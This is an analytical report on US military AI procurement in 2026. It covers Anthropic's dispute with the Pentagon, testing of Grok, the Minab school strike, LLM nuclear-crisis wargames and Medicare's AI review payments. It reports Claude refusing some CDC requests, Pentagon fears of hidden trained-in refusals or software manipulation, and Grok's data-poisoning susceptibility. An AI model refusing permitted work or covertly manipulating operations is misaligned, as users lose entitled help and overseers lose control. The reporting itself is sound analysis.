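| 180 days (8 July 2026) | The memo | Every contract for AI services allows "any lawful use" |
| Six months | The memo | Seven leading projects, including Swarm Forge and GenAI.mil, give their first demonstrations |

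Hegseth ordered the AI office to arrange updates with its suppliers so that the newest models are in military use within 30 days, and made this "a primary procurement criterion" for future models. A supplier that asks for 60 days to test a model on military tasks therefore risks losing the business to one that needs only 30.

The 30 days also start on a date that the company chooses for commercial reasons. If a laboratory moves a model's release from June to May because a rival has just released one, the Pentagon's deadline moves from July to June, although nothing has changed in any war or military budget. Competition for consumer and office customers can therefore bring military use forward, even if military revenue hardly matters to the laboratory. This is the most direct route from commercial pressure to military use in any of these documents.

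But the Pentagon created this route, partly for its own reasons. Hegseth described military AI as a race against adversaries, "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" in American companies. The sellers had already held their four contracts for six months when the memo set the 30-day requirement, but there is no sign that any of them asked for it.

Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly was a greater risk for the department than "imperfect alignment" (alignment is how well a model does what people intend). He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not fixed by law. The department had already cut the staff who oversee weapons tests. Future funding is to depend mainly on how much people use a system and on its "mission impact". Heavy use is a poor sign of reliability, because automation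 bias can lead people to rely on a system even when it is wrong.

Quick updates can be reasonable because a new model may make fewer errors than the one it replaces, and keeping the old one for another six months could do more harm than replacing it after a short test. But a better model can still fail in new ways because of Maven's data or the habits of Maven's users. Thirty days may be enough to find such failures only if the company gives the Pentagon access before the public release.

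Hegseth also told programme managers to insist on modular systems, in which another company can replace a component without the main contractor's help. That would make it easier to remove a faulty model. It would also reopen the competition every time a laboratory released a new model, and speed of delivery would be one of the main criteria.

The Pentagon may not have carried out the memo's order on time. To see whether the deadline shortened testing of a particular model, an investigator needs to know when the model was released to the public, when it was first used on a classified network, and when testing for that use was completed.

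## What happened when suppliers refused

In a January memo, Hegseth gave the Pentagon until July to write "any lawful use" into every AI contract, and Anthropic refused to sell on those terms. A refusal like this resembles a natural experiment because it removes one supplier while the war, the budget and what the military wants stay roughly the same. One company's restraint won't delay a system for long if a rival can deliver the same thing at once, but if replacing the supplier takes months, the refusal has at least bought some time.

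In an early case, Google announced in June 2018 that it would let its Project Maven contract lapse, after about 4,000 employees signed a petition against the work. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Google's exit may have slowed Maven for a while, but the project continued because Palantir took over.

### Four companies relax their rules

Over the following years the large AI companies moved towards military work. Four of them changed their rules within 13 months.

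| Date | Company | Change | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses but kept one on developing weapons | To allow some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | Made exceptions for selected government agencies, for example to analyse foreign intelligence | To allow beneficial government uses |
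| November 2024 | Meta | Let US security agencies and their contractors use its Llama models, which its licence otherwise barred from military use | American open models should set the world standard, ahead of China's |
| February 2025 | Google | Dropped its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons | Democracies should lead in a global competition over AI |

Meta and Google cited rivalry between countries. None of the four companies said it was following a competitor, though a company would be unlikely to admit that. The order of events fits commercial pressure fairly well. Google had the best-known rule and gave it up last, three months after Anthropic and Palantir announced that Claude was coming to classified networks. But the order would be the same if the military had become more interested in language models and asked each company in turn, so the dates don't show which explanation is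 right.

Anthropic repeatedly loosened its rules. By January 2026 its policy for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The policy had prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare" from the beginning. Judge Rita Lin's order describes in detail the dispute that followed.

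### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's platform for everyday work. The Pentagon asked the company to remove every restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. From December to March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft contract language.

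Anthropic had a different argument for each prohibition. Amodei wrote that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law doesn't address, so requiring use to be "lawful" is a weak limit. The company objected to lethal autonomous warfare because it believed, from its own training and testing, that Claude couldn't yet carry it out reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. Only the second argument bears on whether AI goes into weapons too early, and it would allow the company to agree to this use once a model is reliable enough.

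The prohibitions were promises in a contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude, and it could not change the model or switch it off once the military installed it. The company would have had to rely on the Pentagon to keep its promises, or go to court.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to an Anthropic executive, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he added that the department had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law the government can use to compel a company to supply it.

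Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology and gave the military up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Agencies with no part in the dispute acted within days. The Treasury stopped using Claude, the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use Claude.

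Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. A day later, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### OpenAI steps in

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment, according to *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance,' and that's illegal* (Huamani, 2026). OpenAI already had a contract with the Pentagon, which makes the speed less surprising.

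OpenAI's head of national security defended the deal on technical grounds, as Hiebert reports in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. Autonomous systems need a model that runs "at the edge", meaning on or near the weapon. OpenAI would supply its models only through the cloud, so nobody could build them directly into weapons or sensors.

The cloud limit has one advantage over Anthropic's in that it depends on where the software runs rather than on what a user promises. It would keep a large model off a drone that has to work when its radio link is jammed. But a model in a data centre can still rank targets or give armed drones their tasks, and if no person checks the result, the drones become autonomous weapons. The limit also does not prevent mass surveillance, which an agency would normally run in a data centre.

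In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". But he was writing about a rival that had just taken his company's place, and OpenAI had publicly ruled out both mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. The executive in charge of OpenAI's robotics team resigned in protest within days.

### Seven months to replace Claude

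Even with agreements signed, moving the Pentagon's classified work off Claude took months. On 8 June, more than three months after the order, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements in classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, according to Vincent.

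The Pentagon has since stopped using Anthropic's products altogether, according to a BBC report of 5 October relayed in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). The Pentagon had planned to finish replacing them by the end of August but needed longer because so many systems contained Claude. The replacement took a little over seven months, measured from the order of 27 February to the BBC report.

The gap opened at a bad time for the Pentagon, on the eve of the war with Iran, but it hardly restrained the military, which kept using Claude while it prepared the alternatives. It is also unclear whether the refusal delayed any weapon, because the two sides were arguing over a contract term, and Amodei stressed that the company had never objected to a particular military operation. The seven months do show how hard it was to replace a supplier that had been the only one on classified systems.

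A future refusal will probably cause a shorter delay. Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever one thought of Anthropic, because the lead in AI can change every month. The Pentagon now wants several models connected at once. If it achieves that, users will already have a substitute if another supplier withdraws.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had based the designation on two laws, and challenges to them go to different courts. Anthropic sued in both.

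| Date (2026) | Court | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, San Francisco | Temporarily blocks Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the first designation |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. | Declines to suspend the second designation while the case continues |
| 27 August | District court, San Francisco | Rules the government's actions unlawful |
| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. | Upholds the second designation, 2–1 |

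The March injunction lifted the wider ban, but it did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from changing suppliers. The government removed its labels and allowed employees and contractors to keep using Claude, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*.

In August Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The government's only justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the ban, in which he complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The law at issue covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a military system, but the government had no evidence that Anthropic could do so once a model was installed. Lin also doubted that the Pentagon believed in this danger, because Michael kept negotiating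 after the designation. But Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked.

The appeals court applied the other law, which Congress passed in 2018. Two of the three judges held that a supplier can be a risk under it without any bad intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that they read "manipulate" and "deny" in their dictionary senses, so they judged what Anthropic does regardless of its motives. According to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026), the majority also thought the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over the company's opinions.

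Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law isn't aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, agrees and fears that the government can now use the law to force terms on its suppliers. CCIA's members have an interest in a narrow reading of the law. Still, the majority's reasoning applies to other suppliers too. OpenAI's cloud-only rule is also a restriction, and OpenAI could be designated a supply chain risk if the Pentagon came to find that rule unreasonable.

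Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The second designation stands until the court agrees to rehear the case.

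### The government's case

The Pentagon did have a serious worry, because an army that plans an operation around software has to know that the software will work. Eric Hamilton, a government lawyer, said at a March hearing that the Pentagon feared Anthropic would "manipulate the software" if it disliked an operation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic* (2026). Thayer (2026) makes a similar point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. Thayer accepts that a company may turn down the government's business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product.

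Two incidents added to this fear. Michael said that an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with another military supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. The other incident was in 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the refusals.

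The second incident helps to reconcile the two courts' findings. Lin was right that Anthropic couldn't access a model on a military network. But a developer can train refusals into a model before delivery, and the appeals court noted that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. The military can guard against this by testing each new version, as it and its cloud providers already do before they approve a Claude model.

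The government's lawyers told Lin in July that testing isn't enough because AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. But if tests can't show that a model is free of hidden refusals, they also can't show that it will reliably tell soldiers from civilians. Anthropic had given much the same reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, so the problem would be just as serious with the models that replaced it.

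### Race or coercion?

Luke Barnes of New York University saw the start of a "race to the bottom", in which large contracts go to the first company willing to cross an ethical line. Some of the evidence fits this well, because the Pentagon accepted Anthropic's terms until it had other suppliers. Those terms had included the two prohibitions on Claude's use since 2024, and during that time the military gave Anthropic high security clearances and praised its work. In autumn 2025, a few months after signing contracts with three of Anthropic's rivals, the Pentagon demanded that the company drop the prohibitions. News broke on 23 February that xAI's Grok would join Claude on classified systems, and Hegseth delivered the ultimatum the next day, with a remark about other vendors.

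The presence of rivals probably added to Hegseth's confidence, though part of this sequence could have an innocent explanation. The autumn talks were about a new platform, so the terms were open anyway, and the Pentagon may have brought in xAI because the talks with Anthropic were going badly.

Competition does not explain why the government punished Anthropic. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. An ordinary customer would have accepted and let the contract end, and would have had no reason to forbid thousands of other companies to do business with Anthropic. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act did not depend on competition either, because the government could have made the same threat to a monopolist. If Anthropic had been the only AI company, the government might have forced it to comply instead of excluding it.

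Losing the contract to a rival would have cost Anthropic at most about $100 million a year. The company told the court that the government's measures, if they stood in full, would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 20 times the annual value of the contract. Anthropic had every reason to make its estimate large, but the government offered nothing to rebut it.

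Anthropic's rivals therefore made it replaceable, and the state penalized it for refusing. Even in Barnes's version, the buyer starts the race by letting companies know that it will reward whoever drops a limit first. Nothing in the dispute suggests that OpenAI or xAI asked the Pentagon to demand "all lawful uses". But Anthropic clearly did give ground under pressure from a customer with alternatives, since it dropped most of its restrictions before refusing to drop the last two.

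The punishment may affect other suppliers more than it affected Anthropic. Trade associations of government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. A company considering a safety limit now has to weigh the loss of a contract and, while the appeals court's ruling stands, the chance that the Pentagon will label it a security risk. The threat of that label would discourage restraint even in a company with no competitors.

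### What the refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic lost its place on the Pentagon's classified networks, where it had been the only company with a language model for more than a year. A partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract also switched from Claude to a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred corporate customers wrote to ask what the ban meant for them.

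The billions in lost revenue were forecast on the assumption that the measures would stay in force, but the March injunction blocked most of them within a month. The government also narrowed the ban. Its lawyers said contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026). The appeals court described "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" when it refused to suspend the second designation, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

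The refusal evidently did not deter investors. The government's lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen since the dispute began, and the company's record share sale followed in November. Lin answered that the company had done well under the protection of the injunction. It may also have gained customers or recruits who admired the refusal, but its growth had too many other causes for the stock price to be evidence of this. On the evidence so far, a company with large sales elsewhere could afford to refuse the Pentagon. A start-up that depends on defence orders could not have afforded to, and it might have gone out of business before the injunction.

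Anthropic also kept some of its government business because of a new model, Mythos, which it announced in April and which is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Within weeks Amodei was discussing "opportunities for collaboration" with senior White House officials, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use the model. The same administration had called the company a danger to national security six weeks earlier. The episode supports the race account, because a supplier seems able to hold out for longer when it has something its rivals can't yet match.

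### What employees could change

More than 600 Google employees have protested against the company's military AI work since it dropped its pledge on weapons, but without the success of the 2018 protest. In June the Pentagon was testing Google's models as a replacement for Claude on classified systems, and by October, according to 정, the Pentagon had expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI. The employees may still have influenced terms that Google has not published.

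The later protest may have failed partly because it was smaller, since several times as many people signed the petition in 2018. Google's position had also changed. In 2018 it gave up a single contract for analysing video. In 2026 withdrawing would have meant leaving a market in which all its main rivals were active, just after the government had shown how it treats a company that refuses. Even if the protesters had won, the Pentagon would still have had OpenAI and xAI as suppliers.

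Employees had slightly more effect in court. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin in a joint brief that the government's actions would discourage experts from speaking openly about the dangers of AI. Lin cited their statement in finding that those actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking out, one of three things Anthropic had to prove to win its free-speech claim.

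## Whether weapons testing kept pace with fielding

After breaking with Anthropic, the Pentagon had to put other companies' models into Maven during a war. Whether it used each model too early depends on the order of four events: the model's release, the end of testing for its military task, its official approval and its first use in an operation.

If officers used the model before its test ended, the military fielded it only partly tested. The results apply to an earlier version if the company updated the model after the test. A short gap between approval and use doesn't by itself show that testing was rushed, because a thorough test may have come before approval.

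These dates can't show that early use caused harm, because the missing test might not have caught the error. A test of how well a model reads photographs, for example, won't reveal that the model's target list is ten years old.

### What American rules require

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon rewrote in January 2023. The 2023 version does not ban these weapons, but it requires designers to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test the weapons under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to defeat them.

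Senior officials review an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before fielding. At the second review, the weapon needs approval from the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews if there is an urgent military need, but cannot waive the separate legal review.

Most semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, are exempt from the senior reviews. Under the directive, a weapon can count as semi-autonomous even if its software finds, points out and ranks possible targets, as long as a person makes the selection.

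A targeting assistant such as Maven can therefore fall outside the strictest part of the rules, because it fires nothing itself and an officer's approval keeps the attack out of the autonomous category. The directive's testing requirements do apply to semi-autonomous weapons, but it is doubtful that they cover a language model that writes a target list on a headquarters computer. The rules are strictest for a drone that picks out one truck by itself, and looser for software that could wrongly put the same kind of building on hundreds of target lists. The exemption also assumes that the officer makes a real choice, but automation bias may lead the officer to approve the software's suggestions with little scrutiny.

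The directive is a policy, not a law. The board that Hegseth created in January 2026 can waive requirements that are not set by law, so it could presumably waive parts of the directive.

### A testing office cut in half

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that somebody other than the buyers would judge whether new weapons work. The armed services run most of the tests. The office approves the test plans for major programmes and reports the results to Congress.

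In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader). He considered some of its work redundant and expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year. The services still carry out the tests, but the office has fewer independent staff to notice when a test plan is too easy or a programme's managers have ignored a bad result.

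General-purpose models add to the testing work because they change so often. If four suppliers each release a new version every three months, the military has 16 versions a year to test, and it may need to test each one for several jobs. When Hegseth later ordered the military to deploy new models within 30 days of release, the Pentagon had recently lost much of its capacity for independent checks. The Pentagon, as the buyer, made both decisions, and the cut came two months before it signed its contracts with the four AI laboratories.

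### What is known about tests of Grok

In a letter to Hegseth on 15 March 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked why the Pentagon had given xAI access to classified systems despite warnings from other agencies. Warren cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the National Security Agency had found "particular security concerns" in Grok that other models didn't have. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, had also raised concerns. People who had reviewed Grok for the government told the *Journal* that it was more susceptible than other models to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model relies on. The Pentagon's chief of responsible AI had circulated memos about Grok's safety and then resigned, partly over the low priority given to safety.

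Most of these concerns are about security and don't show how often Grok would rank the wrong building as a target. Data poisoning is also relevant to targeting, because an enemy who can plant false reports might distort the model's summaries of them. Warren's last question was whether the Pentagon had put Grok through any test and evaluation process, as it typically does with other purchases. She asked for answers by 30 March.

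| Date | What happened | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | xAI wins a contract worth up to $200 million | Which tests Grok had to pass |
| By 27 February 2026 | The NSA has reviewed Grok and found security concerns | Whether xAI fixed the problems |
| 23 February | News breaks of a deal to use Grok on classified systems | Who approved it, and on what evidence |
| 28 February to 4 March | American forces strike about 2,000 targets | Whether officers used Grok, and for what |
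| 15 March | Warren asks about testing | Whether a test on military tasks had taken place |
| 8 June | The Pentagon is still testing Grok and two rivals as replacements for Claude | The test plan and the results |
| 15 June | Stanley credits Grok in a sworn statement about the strikes | The date of Grok's first use in an operation |

If officers did use Grok in the first four days of the war, they were using it within nine days of the news of the deal. But xAI had held its contract for seven months by then, which was enough time for a serious test. If the Pentagon added Grok to Maven later in the spring, as seems more likely, it had even more time for testing.

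The June dates are harder to reconcile with careful testing. According to Ynetnews' *Pentagon used Musk's Grok AI to fire thousands of missiles at Iran*, Stanley swore that Grok was one of three products ready for mission-critical work on highly classified systems, and credited it with a part in combat. He made the statement a week after a report that the Pentagon was still testing Grok for such systems. Those tests may have covered other tasks or a newer version. If not, officers used Grok in a war before the Pentagon had finished checking it. A dated test report would show which explanation is right. Even if the Pentagon skipped a test, that would not show that xAI had asked it to, since the Pentagon had its own reasons for wanting to replace Claude.

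### The strike on a school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to Just Security, three missiles struck the compound in quick succession while between 170 and 264 pupils were there.

The reported death tolls differ. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, while independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, according to *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, CNN). But *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (Associated Press) gives 168 as the state media's total for children and adults together, so part of the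 disagreement may come from confusion over whether the 168 includes adults.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that by late November the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its investigation into the attack on an Iranian school. An unnamed official told NPR that an early assessment had found the United States at fault (WBHM, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*). Admiral Cooper went less far in May, telling a House committee that the attack "correlated" with an American strike.

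A fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council concluded in September that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the Revolutionary Guard compound next door. Lotz (2026) reports in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* that the mission also found the United States had failed "to do everything feasible to verify" that the target was military. American officials did not answer the mission's requests for information, and the White House rejected its report. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have argued its case against the United States more convincingly.

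The evidence about old maps is fairly consistent, though much of it comes from anonymous officials. Satellite pictures from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound, while pictures from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's report that a separate surveillance tool had detected the change, but nobody had entered it in the target database. The database carried warnings that its information was out of date. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed those warnings for "expediency", and Cohen's sources describe a rush to provide targets for the start of the war.

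AI's role in the strike remains conjecture. In March, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). They said the base would have been on a list the military had built over decades, and that people would have reviewed it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Reviewers who noticed anything odd would normally have asked for a computer comparison of old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. O'Connor, by contrast, mentions media reports of an over-reliance on AI. Nobody has said publicly whether Maven ranked this target, whether a language model summarised its file, or how long the last reviewer spent on it.

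An old list that included the base could have misled officers without any AI, and a more thoroughly tested language model would probably have made no difference if commanders were ignoring warnings. It might have helped to rehearse the whole process, with testers putting a few outdated records into the database and counting how many the staff caught at wartime speed. The base was a fixed site, so officers could have spent another day checking it and lost little except perhaps surprise. The sources attribute the hurry to the opening of the war, and none describes pressure from a company that supplied the software. The known facts about the strike therefore support the claim that checking was rushed, but not that commercial pressure was the reason.

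The military has also been slow to learn from the strike. By early July, leaders had not ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. An American official told Cohen that the separate investigation was meant to replace that stage. Other sources complained that Central Command had locked away interviews that could have helped officers who were still launching strikes avoid the same mistake.

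### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested the military judgement of general-purpose models in games. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games, six between each pair of models and one between each model and a copy of itself. On each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

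At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever gave in, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but became far more aggressive as a known deadline approached. Tests without a deadline may therefore give a misleading picture of how a model would advise a headquarters in a hurry.

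The game is very different from Maven. Nobody has proposed giving a language model command of a nuclear arsenal, and a model that ranks missile batteries doesn't decide whether to start a war. Models may also behave differently in a game than they would in real use, and the result depends on the scenarios and on how the designer described the choices. Payne did not have people play the same games, so there is no human baseline for the 95 percent figure. The result is good evidence that a model can favour escalation in some settings, but it doesn't reliably show how often one would do so in real use.

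An earlier experiment, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), did have a human baseline. Lamparth and colleagues gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate the same players. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but they differed significantly on particular actions, and the differences varied by model. Those models are now old, but if newer ones differ from one another as much, the Pentagon cannot assume that tests of one supplier's model still apply when it switches to another's.

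### Boats that collided

Trials of self-steering vehicles are closer to real use because the machines have to cope with water, weather and broken radio links. During a US Navy test off California in July 2025, a drone boat stalled, and while staff were trying to fix its software, another hit it, flew over its deck and landed in the water. Reuters, which reported the collision, also described an earlier test in which a drone boat suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and its captain fell into the sea. The Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with the supplier of some of the control software.

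The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen drone boats using Anduril's software had failed in a Navy exercise that May. Sailors warned afterwards that the problems could lead to deaths. Anduril said that failures are a normal part of developing weapons.

Anduril has a point, since a trial in which nothing fails is probably too easy. The Navy's response matters more, and the paused contract shows that a bad result held up a supplier. Sending a boat to war with the same fault would be evidence of fielding too early. These accidents also do not show anything about language models, because the boats used narrow software for steering and coordination.

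Targeting software that works in a trial can still fail when the enemy hides. Air Force Times quotes Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, as saying that automatic targeting catches "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged.

### Whether faster targeting can spare civilians

Delay can also kill civilians. If officers find a missile launcher an hour sooner, they may destroy it before it fires at a city. Software can compare far more pictures and records than people can, and the staff it frees could check for civilians. Albergotti argues that AI could have prevented the strike in Minab, because the school appeared in Iranian business listings and an internet search might have found it. He compares military AI with self-driving cars, which have caused some terrible accidents but, in his view, far fewer deaths than human drivers.

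The Decoder reports that some targeting experts also want software to check every target against public services such as Google Maps and send anything odd to a person. This is probably the best use of AI that the disaster suggests, and it would be easy to test on past mistakes. But a surveillance tool had already detected the changes at the school. Better detection won't save lives if the findings don't reach the target list or if commanders are allowed to ignore the warnings.

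Maven identified about 60 percent of objects correctly, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times cites. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30 percent. People can correct the software's labels, so what matters to someone living near a target is how well the person and the software do together, which the data don't show. The data are also at least two years old and concern narrow vision models.

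Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven has reduced harm to civilians. One case is from the 2019 raid on Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two farm workers died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. The military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but it could not determine that the men inside were on their way home from an olive press.

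A rise in civilian deaths after Maven's arrival doesn't prove that Maven caused the increase, because the number of strikes and their locations can change at the same time. A fair comparison would measure civilian deaths per strike on similar targets, with and without the software. It would also measure total deaths, because software that halved deaths per strike but led to three times as many strikes would increase the total by half.

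Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. Software that only copies what staff already do can speed up that kind of error. Lewis thinks that AI tools could help prevent harm but that armies rarely ask for such features and so don't get them.

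## Paying companies to review medical care

Outsiders can't see how the Pentagon pays most of its AI suppliers. But Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, has published the formula it uses to pay companies to review medical care with AI. Under it, a company earns money when it refuses a treatment and nothing when it approves one.

These reviews are a form of prior authorization. A doctor asks the payer to approve a treatment before giving it, and the payer checks the request against its coverage rules. If the doctor goes ahead without approval, the payer may refuse to pay. A payer that funds only some steroid injections has to decide who gets one, even though injections aren't scarce in the way donated kidneys are.

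Private insurers routinely use prior authorization because they have few other ways to limit unneeded care. About a third of insured American adults say that, apart from cost, it is their biggest burden in getting care, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026). Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors' bills directly, rarely required prior authorization before 2026.

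### One company for each state

In July 2025, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, announced a six-year test of prior authorization called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). It began on 1 January 2026 in six states and covers 13 services, including steroid injections in the spine, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal. Emergency care is exempt.

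CMS chose one technology company for each state. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. A doctor sends the company a request with the patient's records.
2. The company's software and clinicians compare it with Medicare's existing coverage rules, normally within three days.
3. If the request meets the rules, the company approves it for 120 days.
4. If it doesn't, a clinician has to confirm this before the company refuses. The doctor can resubmit the request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with a clinician.

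Doctors may also treat the patient without asking. The company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

The six companies competed for a place in the test, and they may compete again if CMS adds states or services. They don't compete for doctors while the test is running, because a doctor in Ohio can't take a request to the company that covers Texas. Any commercial pressure on their daily decisions therefore comes mostly from the payment formula.

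### What a refusal is worth

For each refusal that qualifies, CMS pays:

payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × payment rate × quality multiplier

- The **regional benchmark** is what Medicare paid on average, over the previous 12 months, for a visit that included the service, adjusted to current local prices.
- The **discount** is the share of claims for that service that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in the same state in 2025. It keeps the company from being rewarded for savings that Medicare was already making.
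- The **payment rate** is 25 percent.
- The **quality multiplier** is 100 percent for a company that earns at least 85 percent of the available points for things like accuracy and speed. It falls to 95 percent for a score of 60 to 84, and to 90 percent below that.

The company gets nothing if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and wins approval. If an appeal succeeds after CMS has paid, CMS takes the money back.

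Suppose the benchmark is $10,000, the discount is 10 percent and the company has a full quality score. The company then earns $10,000 × 0.9 × 0.25 = $2,250 for each refusal that stands. Suppose also that it wrongly refuses some requests, and that doctors who challenge these refusals win 80 percent of the time. If doctors challenge one in eight of the wrong refusals, 10 percent are overturned, and if they challenge all of them, 80 percent are. The table also assumes that the company pays $100 for another review each time a doctor challenges a refusal.

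| Average earnings from a wrong refusal | 10% overturned | 80% overturned |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 service, full quality score | $2,025 | $450 |
| $10,000 service, lowest quality score | $1,823 | $405 |
| $10,000 service, full score, after the cost of challenges | $2,013 | $350 |
| $500 service, full score, after the cost of challenges | $89 | −$78 |

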